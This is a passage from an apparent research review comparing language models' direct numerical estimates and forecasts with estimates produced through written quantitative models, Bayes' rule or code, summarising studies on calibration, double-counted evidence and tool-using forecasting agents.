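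In *OpenEstimate*, changing the prompt or the reasoning effort had little effect on accuracy or calibration. Renda and colleagues tried asking for percentiles or for a mean and standard deviation instead of the distribution's parameters. The percentile prompt also told the language model to list known facts, relevant factors and possible biases first, but this more elaborate written analysis did little by itself to improve the estimates.

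Newer models were badly overconfident in a similar test. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. The wording may explain part of this. In an example question, the models were asked for "a 95% confidence interval" on a survey percentage. A statistician could take that to mean only the sampling error, which is small in a large survey.

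A conformal correction again brought coverage close to the target in most cases. This version multiplied the width of every range by the same factor, so wider ranges grew more. More reasoning effort did not consistently help. In a small follow-up experiment, web search made Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro significantly less accurate, and Gemini Pro's median error rose by 77%. Looking up the inputs to a written model might therefore not improve them either, at least if the search returns figures for a slightly different population.

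### Ranges for future quantities

The results are better for quantities in the news. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven language models on 1,000 questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of that year's silver shortage. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from before that period. Their 90% ranges contained the correct answer between 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than older ones from the same company, so today's models probably do better still.

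If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, these ranges were about half to three quarters as wide as they should have been. Stating the confidence level in the prompt improved coverage. GPT-5.4 had 75% coverage when the prompt asked for a 90% range and 68% when it didn't specify a level. More reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but hardly changed GPT-5.1's.

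Coverage also depended strongly on the size of the answer. For most of the language models, it was above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when the true value was above 100,000. This is a reason to expect written quantitative models to help somewhat, because they often replace one large number with several small ones, as in the coffee example. However, news questions with large answers may be harder for other reasons, and several language models also scored poorly on quantities below 1. These data don't show whether the same language model would give better ranges for the parts of a large quantity than for the whole.

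### Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging several direct answers removes only random error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of the total error is random. They gave 529 Fermi problems from Kalyan and colleagues' collection to 15 open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and collected 2.5 million answers. Depending on the model, 30 to 63% of answers were wrong by more than a factor of 100.

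Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error in each answer, measured in powers of ten, into three parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + u

Here μ is the language model's average error over all questions, cⱼ is the further error that it makes on question j every time, and u is the random remainder. For the typical model, cⱼ accounted for 90.6% of the variance. If ρ is this share, N answers from the same model are worth only

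N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers are worth about 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%, although it would have fallen by 74 to 79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each question.

Combining different language models helped only a little more than using one model, because they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than single-model teams, but did not beat the best of the five. Letting the models debate produced agreement but did not remove the shared error. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which explains about 17% of the shared error. The cause of the rest is unclear, but mistakes in the answer key account for little of it, since removing the 29 suspicious questions hardly changed the result.

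These results also cast doubt on the remedy that the perception-tunnel theory implies, which is to widen a range by asking repeatedly. This works only if the answers vary. For five of the 15 models, the middle half of a team's five answers was a single number on at least half of the questions. The study used a low randomness setting, but raising it made the answers more varied without improving their average much.

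Averaging a language model's direct answers helps less than it would if their errors were purely random, because the answers share some of the same error. Writing an explicit quantitative model could therefore have a real advantage over averaging if it changes that shared error. Asking the same language model for more programs will not change the error if they all contain the same misconception.

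### Code against prose on exact problems

The best-known comparison of code with prose reasoning, *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023), used problems with exact answers. Its five data sets covered school arithmetic, the same arithmetic with larger numbers, dates, counting objects and repeating words according to instructions. Two OpenAI models and two from Meta's Llama 2 family either reasoned in prose or wrote a Python program that computed the answer.

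Programs had the lower expected calibration error in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and data set: all ten with the OpenAI models, but only five of ten with Llama 2. Accuracy usually rose too, which could explain the better calibration. After controlling for accuracy, Kabra and colleagues still found a significant calibration benefit for the OpenAI models, but none for Llama 2.

In a typical problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the model must find the total number of bolts. Unlike an estimation question, the problem includes every input and has one correct formula, so code mainly prevents calculation errors.

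The measure of confidence is also a problem, because it rises when answers vary less, whether or not they are right. Kabra and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each problem and counted how many agreed, rather than having the language models state their confidence. If eight of the ten programs return 3, the confidence in 3 is 80%. Programs for the same problem tend to look alike, since they set up the variables, combine them and return a result. For the OpenAI models, answers from programs usually varied less than answers from prose.

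When one OpenAI model wrote programs to count objects, they were right 98% of the time and almost always agreed, so the high confidence was justified. The calibration error fell from 0.29 with prose to 0.02 with code. If all ten programs had made the same wrong assumption, the confidence would have been 100% and the accuracy zero. Lower diversity therefore improves calibration only when the answers are right more often than their agreement suggests. Less random sampling also reduces diversity, and it improved the larger Llama 2 model's calibration with prose.

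Agreement among a language model's repeated answers is a particularly poor guide to uncertainty in Fermi estimates. With the typical error shares that Fortuna and Bertalanič found, a 90% range built from the spread of those answers would contain the truth only about 40% of the time, even if the errors were normally distributed and the model had no overall bias.

Later studies found that the effect of tools depends on what they do and how researchers measure confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, state its confidence directly. On mathematics problems that it got wrong with and without tools, a prompt to use Python lowered its average confidence from about 97% to between 90 and 92%, which is still far too high for wrong answers. The same prompt cut accuracy on one problem set from 63% to 49%, while training the model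 to use Python raised it to 77%. Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers to factual questions. A quantitative model that takes its inputs from the web could produce both effects.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested language models that also read images. Written reasoning improved their calibration in all sixteen comparisons when confidence was measured by agreement between sampled answers, but usually worsened it when confidence was measured by the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned for longer, especially when they were wrong. So Kabra and colleagues' result may not carry over to confidence that a language model states, or to ranges, which none of these studies tested.

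### Written models for uncertain questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič also ran the test that comes closest to measuring whether a written model improves estimates of uncertain quantities. In the baseline, the prompt told five small models to break each quantity into factors, but to give the final number before the factors. The models' extended thinking was turned off, so the number was in effect a direct answer and the factors were an explanation of it. In the other condition, the models listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them.

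The calculated answers were much worse, with the average error rising by 0.54 powers of ten (a factor of about 3.5) and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rising from 51.5% to 66.9%. Supplying constants such as the world population and the density of water increased the error further. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that correct arithmetic does not help when the factors are wrong, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong intuition. Answers to the same question also varied much more, as expected from the formula for combining errors when the factors are very uncertain.

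This is evidence against assuming that a calculation must help, but the test conditions were unfavorable. The models had to write the factors as bare numbers, without units, before explaining them. They could only multiply and divide, so they couldn't add up separate groups. About 7% of their responses produced no usable answer. A current system can reason first, label its units, look up inputs and reconsider an absurd result. Even the small models did somewhat better when a prompt described how to split the problem and warned about units but let them give the final number themselves. In six models that ran both versions, this prompt reduced the average error by 0.20 powers of ten.

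A more elaborate kind of written model, a probabilistic program, did well in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025). People and language models read short stories about sports such as tug-of-war and canoe racing, and judged how strong an athlete was or who would win next. The same language model answered directly, reasoned in prose, or wrote a probabilistic program. To write the program, it translated the story into formal observations, listed relevant background factors and how they depend on each other, and turned these into code. A standard algorithm then computed the probabilities.

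The programs matched people's judgments better than either kind of answer without a program, even when the stories contained unexpected new facts. But people can be wrong, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the programs came closer to the truth. The method also generates several candidates at each stage and keeps the best, so some of the advantage could come from the extra computation.

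*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a language model to give the probabilities that such programs compute. After training, Llama 3 8B's direct answers were closer to the programs' results. If those results are accurate, this training could give a language model some of the benefit of a written model without writing one each time. But the comparison treats the programs' results as the correct answers, so it can't show whether the programs were accurate.

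No published experiment appears to have asked one current language model for ranges on the same uncertain quantities both directly and through a Fermi or Monte Carlo program. Without that comparison, the case that writing a program improves calibration is weak. If the input ranges in the coffee program contained the true value 75% of the time, about the rate GPT-5.4 achieved on news questions, the output range would also contain it 75% of the time if the input errors were independent, and about 61% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.5. Leaving a factor out of the program would probably lower that rate further.

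Writing an explicit quantitative model could more plausibly improve accuracy for a current system that can look up its inputs. The worst results came from Kalyan and colleagues' T5 and the small models with a calculator, which were weak and had to supply the inputs themselves.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. It could use the questions in *QuantSightBench* to compare ranges that a model gives directly, gives after splitting the problem in prose, and computes with a program. Each method would get the same articles and the same amount of computing, and researchers would score the ranges before and after a conformal correction. If the program's advantage disappeared after the correction, it came mostly from wider ranges. If the advantage remained, the program either produced better central estimates or was better at giving wide ranges to the questions that needed them.

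## Forecasts made from the same evidence, with and without an explicit formula

Researchers have compared a language model's own judgment with an explicit formula on the same evidence for probabilities, but not for ranges. Two experiments from 2026 had conflicting results. Chen and colleagues found that combining the evidence by Bayes' rule gave better forecasts than giving the model all of it in a single prompt. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that Bayes' rule did worse than the model's own running judgment. The starting probabilities, or priors, probably explain much of the disagreement. Murphy's formula seems to have started almost half of its questions at 50%, and Chen and colleagues' method also did worse than the single prompt when they removed its prior.

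### One update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an event by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if it won't. The probability of a particular news article is hard to estimate, so Murphy instead asks the language model to assume the event will happen and rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the search results would be of such a world. A separate prompt asks for the same rating assuming the event won't happen. He adds 0.5 to each score to avoid dividing by zero, then divides the first by the second.

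Suppose the prior is 30% and the scores are 7 and 3. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 and the ratio is 7.5/3.5 = 2.14. Multiplying them gives new odds of 0.918, which is a probability of 0.48.

Murphy also *tempers* the evidence, which means raising the ratio to a power α, usually between 0 and 1:

new odds = old odds × (L_yes / L_no)^α

Tempering with α = 0.35 shrinks the ratio from 2.14 to 1.31, so the forecast rises only to 0.36. Tempering weakens all the evidence equally, in case the items overlap or the language model overstates their strength.

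Overlapping evidence can distort a forecast substantially. If two websites carry the same agency report and the formula treats them as separate evidence, the odds become 0.429 × 2.14² = 1.97 and the forecast rises from 0.48 to 0.66, although the second website added no information. Tempering with α = 0.5 would bring the forecast back to 0.48. But the same setting would also weaken evidence that appeared only once, lowering the forecast from the correct 0.48 to 0.39.

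### LEAP: one evidence item at a time

Chen and colleagues collected evidence once for each question and gave it to both methods. In the baseline, the language model read the question and all the evidence and gave its forecast in a single pass. In their system, LEAP, the language model looked at each piece of evidence separately and labelled how strongly it supported or opposed each possible answer. Fixed tables then converted the labels into likelihoods. For example, on questions that can have several correct options, evidence that strongly supports an option is normally given a likelihood of 0.85 if the option is correct and 0.15 if it is not, a ratio of 5.7.

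LEAP takes its prior from historical data if the question concerns something with a reliable record, such as a share price. Otherwise it prompts the language model for a prior without showing it any evidence, or gives every option the same probability. As a safeguard, the language model identifies the source of each item of evidence, and LEAP keeps only one item per source. LEAP can also rate each item several times and give it less weight if the ratings are inconsistent.

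Chen and colleagues tested five language models on 347 questions. The table shows accuracy (the share of questions where the most probable option was correct) and the Brier score (lower is better).

| Language model | Accuracy, single prompt | Accuracy, LEAP | Brier, single prompt | Brier, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
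| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

Accuracy rose for all five models, by between 1.7 and 8.2 percentage points. The Brier score improved clearly for two models and slightly for a third, and was almost unchanged for the others. Chen and colleagues average the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over the options, so a forecast of 25% for each of four options scores 0.19, about the same as the best result in the table. The scores are therefore useful for comparing the two methods, but they don't show that either forecasts well.

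When LEAP processed evidence that four existing agent frameworks had gathered, average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 41.9% and the Brier score fell from 0.481 to 0.316.

A comparison like this can favour the formula for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule. LEAP had a prior that the single prompt lacked, and it used about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Chen and colleagues checked both differences on a subset of 60 questions with GPT-5.4 mini, and removed parts of LEAP one at a time.

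| Method | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt, given LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two such answers (about as many tokens as LEAP) | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Linear opinion pool (averages probabilities instead of multiplying likelihoods) | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without removing duplicate sources | 0.230 | 0.158 |
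| LEAP without repeated ratings | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Giving the single prompt the same prior and a similar number of tokens closed about 30% of its gap with LEAP in Brier score and 38% in calibration error. The rest of LEAP's advantage must come from how it uses the evidence. LEAP still scored better without repeated ratings, when it used slightly fewer tokens than the single prompt with the prior.

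The prior mattered most to LEAP's performance. Without it, LEAP had a worse calibration error than the single prompt (0.213 versus 0.184) and a worse Brier score. So rating each piece of evidence separately and multiplying the results is not enough alone to outperform a language model that reads all the evidence at once.

The calibration figures are rough because the subset is small. If 60 forecasts fell into four equal groups, all at about 70% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of about 0.09, because 15 questions per group are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. LEAP's 0.088 is about as low as one could expect, and differences of two or three hundredths in the table could easily be due to chance.

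Two questions illustrate LEAP's better calibration. On a question about identifying a cathedral from several clues, the single prompt gave 85% to the wrong building, while LEAP gave 54% to the right one. On a question about a text's publication date, with no usable evidence, LEAP gave 25% to each of the four options, while the single prompt gave 63% to a wrong one. LEAP also reduced overconfidence more when the answer was further away, by 13 percentage points at 7 days and 23 points at 60 days.

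### Murphy's replay of the same searches

Murphy built a forecasting agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, that searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step it updates a structured summary of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. Despite the name, no formula links one probability to the next. The language model generates a new probability after reading the new results, so this report counts its forecasts as direct answers.

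He reports accuracy as a *Brier Index*, which converts the average Brier score to a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(Brier score))

A perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

For the comparison, Murphy took 80 questions that the agent had already worked through and replayed its searches. At each step, he had a language model rate the new search results as described above, then used Bayes' rule to update the forecast. He tried eight versions, which differed in what else he gave the model along with the results.

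| Forecast | Best α | Brier Index | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's running judgment | – | 70.4 | 0.083 |
| Prior alone | – | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| Bayes' rule, each search rated on its own | 0.05 | 63.1 | 0.114 |
| Bayes' rule, with the query and the agent's evidence summary | 0.35 | 64.9 | 0.097 |
| Bayes' rule, with shortened results, the query, the agent's summary and earlier results | 0.35 | 65.7 | 0.103 |

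The prior alone had a Brier score of 0.136, the best Bayesian version 0.117, and the agent's running judgment 0.088. Using the same evidence, the formula improved on the prior by about two fifths as much as the agent's judgment did.

The version that rates each search on its own is the closest to LEAP, and it did no better than the prior. Its best α was 0.05, which gives the evidence almost no weight. When the language model also received the full text of every earlier search, the best α was zero. Ratings were more useful when the language model received a short summary of the information the agent already had, presumably because it could then judge what the new results added.

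In a separate experiment, Murphy ran the agent with and without the structured summary on 400 questions, five times each, and averaged the five forecasts. The summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 the index fell by 0.4, which could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the gain came from questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, where the agents also saw the current market or crowd forecast. That forecast alone scored 81.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the summary, so its own research made the forecast worse. With the summary, it scored 84.2, and its five forecasts for each question were much closer together. The summary may have kept the agent from overreacting to whatever it found last. It may also have led to better searches, since the two versions did not work from the same evidence. Either way,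 the agent benefited from organising the evidence in words, without a formula to combine it.

### The prior explains much of the disagreement

Murphy's formula started from the market price, or from 50% if there was none. The 80 questions had 154 outcomes in total. In his data, a market question has one outcome, while a question about a statistic, such as a share price or a chess ranking, has about three because it asks about several dates. About 37 of the 80 questions must therefore have been about statistics and started at 50%. At a Brier score of 0.25 each, these questions account for about 85% of the total error of the prior alone.

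For many of the questions, 50% is a very poor starting estimate. In the benchmark's past questions, those asking whether a vaccine would exist by a given date had always resolved no, and those about swimming world records had resolved yes 99% of the time. Murphy calculated such base rates for each type of question. On the full set of 200 questions from the same date, a baseline that used only market prices and these base rates scored 81.4 on market questions and 56.7 on the others.

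For the mix of questions that Murphy replayed, those scores give a Brier Index of about 67, higher than any Bayesian version reached. This estimate assumes that the 80 questions resemble the full set, and they seem to, since the same calculation with 50% priors gives 63.2 and the measured score was 63.1. If so, a better prior alone would have improved the score more than all the evidence that the formula processed did.

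The agent didn't have this disadvantage, because its instructions were to start from a base rate and it could draw on whatever it knew about vaccines or chess rankings. Murphy found that supplying the calculated base rates hardly changed the agent's forecasts.

On this reading, both experiments show that Bayes' rule does worse than a language model's own judgment when the formula has no good prior. It isn't clear whether Murphy's formula would have matched the agent with a better prior. It would have if the evidence had improved the better prior as much as it improved the actual one. But the evidence would probably have improved it less, because some of the measured gain came from correcting the bad priors.

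### Other differences between the experiments

The formulas were also compared with different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with a single pass by mostly small, cheap models. Across all five models, the worse the single-prompt Brier score was, the more LEAP improved it. Murphy used a much stronger baseline, an agent that updated its forecast step by step and chose its own searches, so the replayed evidence was what the agent itself had looked for. His main system runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash supplied the ratings for the formula, so the agent probably also had the stronger model.

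Murphy's way of eliciting likelihoods limited how far decisive evidence could move the formula's forecast. The most extreme scores, 10 and 0, give a ratio of 10.5/0.5 = 21, which tempering with α = 0.35 reduces to 2.9. A single search can therefore move a 50% forecast to at most 74%, even if it finds an official announcement that settles the question, whereas the agent could go straight to 98%. LEAP's tables allow larger ratios, for instance up to 199 when an automatic check confirms or rules out an option.

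Typicality ratings also work poorly for some evidence. For a question about the share price of NextEra Energy, the agent's notes included a trend analysis that put the chance of a rise at 0.41. A language model that judges directly can adopt that figure. To get from 50% to about 41% by Bayes' rule, a model using typicality ratings would have to rate the text 4 for a world where the price rises and 6 for a world where it doesn't, and tempering would still move the result back to 47%. Asking for the likelihood ratio in a single question was worse. Murphy reports that the answers were inflated and often in the wrong direction.

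Murphy chose the best α for each version on the same 80 questions he used to score it. This favors the formula, so it cannot explain why the formula lost. Chen and colleagues fixed their settings before the final runs. Halving or doubling the strength of LEAP's evidence raised its Brier score only from 0.206 to about 0.215, so its advantage does not depend on setting that strength precisely.

Both samples are small, however. Murphy gives no margin of error for the gap between the agent and the best formula, which is 0.030 in Brier score. The 95% interval for another comparison in the same test, the effect of removing the agent's summary, runs from −0.012 to 0.029. If the margin for the main gap is similar, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be. Chen and colleagues ran every test five times on the same 347 questions, and the results varied little between runs. The scores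 could still differ on another set of questions.

More than half of those questions are not forecasts. Chen and colleagues took 157 from FutureX, a set of forecasting questions, and 190 from two tests of finding information online, for which they wrote plausible wrong options. The cathedral question is one of the 190. Its answer already exists, and each page can confirm or exclude an option, which suits a method that rates pages one by one. LEAP's advantage also holds for forecasts. On the FutureX part of the small subset, it reduced the Brier score from 0.284 to 0.214, a larger reduction than on one of the two information-finding sets.

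These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differed in all these ways at once. One could easily test the effect of the prior by rerunning Murphy's replay with his own base rates instead of 50%. Having the same language model supply both the ratings and the running judgment would test another explanation.

### Evidence counted twice

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses an example from Wittgenstein to illustrate the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. A man doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that rely on the same agency report would give him a little more evidence, but less than two that had reported the story independently.

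LEAP used source labels to remove duplicates, which cut the average number of items per question from 5.1 to 4.4. Without this step, its calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.158. Grouping all pages from the same website cut the average further, to 3.7. This slightly improved calibration but worsened the Brier score, probably because it also discarded some independent evidence.

The prior can overlap with the evidence too. In an example from Chen and colleagues, LEAP forecasts the highest price that Apple shares will reach the next day. Its prior is based on the last seven daily highs and centred on $250.74. One evidence item is the previous day's high, also $250.74, which the formula treats as new information with about a fifth of the total weight. Including this item barely moves the forecast but narrows its spread by 11%.

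A market price causes the same problem on a larger scale, because traders have already read the news that an agent finds. If Murphy's formula starts from that price and then multiplies in evidence from the articles, it counts much of the news twice. This could be one reason such low values of α worked best. The forecasting system of Cao and colleagues tries to avoid the problem with a scope check, which rejects any factor the base probability already covers. It also merges or drops factors with a common cause. Their comparison did not hold the evidence fixed, so it can't show how much these checks contribute.

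Telling a language model to ignore repeated sources can make its forecasts worse. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this on artificial problems where they could calculate the correct probability exactly. Two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source, and told the language models all of these figures.

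The correct weight for repeated reports depends heavily on this correlation. Suppose the prior is 50% and one source issues three reports that all say yes:

| Correlation between reports from one source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3 reports | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 reports | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 report | 65% |

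Counting each source once gives 65% in every row, which is correct only for exact copies. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once in all 744 problems, and the average squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044. The rule's own error is almost exactly that large, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies.

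Strong current models can therefore combine dependent evidence very accurately without being given a rule if they know how reliable the reports are and how strongly the reports depend on each other, but with real news they have to guess both.

Tempering with α = 1/3 gives the correct answer when multiplying the ratios for three exact copies of an item. The value of 0.35 that worked best in two of Murphy's three strongest versions is therefore about right for evidence in which every item appears three times. His searches were probably not that repetitive, so the low value probably also compensated for unreliable ratings and for the overlap with market prices.

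### Formulas that serve many cases

LEAP and Murphy's formula combine different evidence for each question. Two earlier systems reuse one structure across many cases, which makes them more like the statistical formulas that outperformed clinicians.

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts with a general decision, such as whether to build a charging station at a given location. A language model lists the relevant factors and rates 128 random combinations of them on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An algorithm then finds a probability for each value of each factor, so that a formula reproduces these ratings as closely as possible. For a new location, the language model only identifies which values apply, and the formula computes the probability. The formula assumes that the factors are independent and that the prior is 50%.

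People compared 350 pairs of conditions and judged which one better supported an outcome, or whether both supported it equally. BIRD's probabilities matched their judgments with an F1 score of 0.59 (1 is perfect, and guessing scores 0.33), while language models' direct probability estimates scored only about 0.3. But GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it was given both conditions together and asked only to pick the stronger one. Much of BIRD's advantage therefore came from the difficulty of assigning fine-grained probabilities to cases one at a time.

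The exact weights mattered fairly little. Giving every favourable factor 75% and every unfavourable one 25% scored 0.57, and counting the share of favourable factors scored 0.53. This resembles Dawes's finding that equal weights often work well. But agreement with people's judgments doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. When Feng and colleagues used the probabilities to choose between two outcomes, BIRD beat prose reasoning with Llama 3.1 on all three test sets, by less than two percentage points on each. With Llama 2, it beat prose reasoning on only one of the three.

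In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave language models the diagrams of 80 published Bayesian networks and asked them to fill in the probabilities. A Bayesian network's diagram shows which variables depend on which, and each variable has a table of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of lung cancer for smokers and for non-smokers. Most models came closer to the published figures than a baseline that gave every outcome equal probability. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the ordinary models from the same companies.

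A test on nine classification problems compared GPT-4o's reasoning in prose with a network that used GPT-4o's probabilities. Prose scored 0.54 on average, on a measure where random guessing scored 0.50, and the network scored 0.57 or 0.61, depending on the type of diagram. Results varied widely between problems. The network did much better than prose on one heart disease problem (0.87 against 0.55) and much worse on predicting politicians' parties from their votes (0.24 against 0.50).

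Adding a little data improved the scores more than using the network did. When Nafar and colleagues combined GPT-4o's probabilities with only ten real records, the average scores for the two types of network diagram rose to 0.70 and 0.72, compared with 0.63 and 0.69 for the records alone. The 0.70 is somewhat inflated because the researchers had derived that type of diagram from the full training data. The 0.72 came from the other type, which assumes that all the clues are independent once the answer is known.

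## Forecasting agents and estimation tools in use

In those experiments, researchers designed the formulas and decided when to apply them, but in a working system the language model often does both. For a single forecast, it may search for news, run a simulation, ignore the result and answer in prose. Developers publish scores for such systems, but each score measures the whole system, and very few comparisons change only the calculation.

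### Search, reading and Python together

The *Forecast-Dojo* environment provides a large set of such scores for agents that use code as an advisory model. Ye and colleagues tested 12 language models on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026. The models forecast each event on several dates before it closed, once without tools and once with a news archive search, a full-article reader, and Python. The archive showed only articles published by the forecast date.

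The tools improved accuracy for all 12 models and lowered their Brier scores by 0.096 to 0.197. These scores sum the squared errors across all options, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Brier, no tools | Brier, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
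| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 |
| Same probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.771 |

Python's share of this gain is unknown, because the researchers never removed Python alone. They also counted calls to the three tools together (17 to 137 per forecast, depending on the model), so we can't tell how often the agents used Python. The models without tools still did calculations, because their prompt asked them to write out arithmetic step by step, including base rates and Bayesian updates. The main difference between the two conditions was therefore access to news.

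The timing of the gains also suggests that they came from news. Without tools, the average score stayed near 0.769 throughout an event. With tools, it fell from 0.670 in the first third of the event to 0.606 in the last (lower is better). The agents had Python on every date, so Python alone can't explain why the gap widened as new articles appeared. The agents' scores improved by 0.071 between dates with a lot of new evidence, but by only 0.007 between dates with little. Code may have helped the agents use the new articles, for example by projecting an updated total.

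The tools also made forecasts at least ten times as expensive. For the five proprietary models, the average cost per forecast rose from $0.18–$0.28 to $2.74–$5.85.

### Rules for when to compute

The instructions to the agents list five kinds of calculation that often come up in forecasting (the examples here are invented):

- **Extrapolation** compares the current pace with the pace needed. A film that has earned $440 million and must reach $500 million in 20 days needs $3 million a day, so at $2 million a day it will fall short.
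- **Base rates** turn past counts into a probability. If something happened k times in n years and t years remain, the chance that it happens again is 1 − exp(−kt/n). A volcano that erupted four times in ten years has an 18% chance of erupting in the next six months.
- **Probability algebra** covers chains of conditions, weighted scenarios and Bayes' rule.
- **Simulation** is for uncertain quantities that interact, such as the remaining matches of a football season.
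- **Buckets** are answer options that divide up a range of numbers. An agent that expects inflation of 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, can calculate a 16% chance for "below 2.8%" instead of guessing it.

In most of these cases the formula is standard and the agent can look up the inputs. Otherwise the warning about simulating guesses applies, and agents with tools may compute only with numbers they found in their research. The prompt for models without tools also allows numbers that the model can "reasonably bound".

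The strict rule excludes many Fermi estimates. The coffee program would fail it because all three of its input ranges are guesses. The experiment in which small models did worse with a calculator somewhat supports the rule. But guessed inputs helped people estimate world wheat production, so a better rule might allow them if the agent is clearly surer of them than of the answer. Ye and colleagues did not run the agents without this guidance, so its effect on forecasts is unknown.

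### Reading the articles without code

A second study in the same environment comes closer to separating the effect of news from the effect of calculation. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search and forecast by rewarding it for accurate probabilities. The agent could also run Python. Training lowered its Brier score on the *Forecast-Dojo* events from 0.731 to 0.626.

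To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers saved the articles the agent had found before and after training. They then gave these articles to language models without tools, which had to forecast directly from them.

| Reader without tools | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
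| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The articles alone lowered the Brier score by 0.10 to 0.14. Most of the 12 models in the first study improved by about as much with all three tools together. The studies tested different models, so one can't subtract one gain from the other, but news without any code is enough to produce an improvement of this size.

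The trained model scored 0.628 when it read its own articles without tools and 0.626 as a full agent with Python (lower is better). If both scores cover the same forecasts, running code added almost nothing. The untrained model did better as a reader (0.702) than as an agent (0.731). This evidence is indirect because the agent may rarely have used Python. Reading all the articles at once may also be easier than finding them one by one, which could hide a benefit from the code.

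Training improved the forecasts mainly by changing how the model turned evidence into probabilities. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, while better articles improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. A language model can therefore learn to judge evidence considerably better without writing a formula.

### A standard formula against direct forecasts

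Calculation had a clear advantage in a test on simulated epidemics. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to forecast events in simulated worlds. The researchers can rerun each world 1,000 times from the same point to closely estimate the true probabilities. For each epidemic, in a population of 5,000, the models received the disease's parameters and the infection counts up to day 20, then gave five percentiles for the number of new infections by day 40 or 60.

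Lee and colleagues compared these direct answers with the SIR model, a standard set of equations that divides a population into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered people. In daily steps, with a total population of N, it is roughly:

new infections = β × S × I / N

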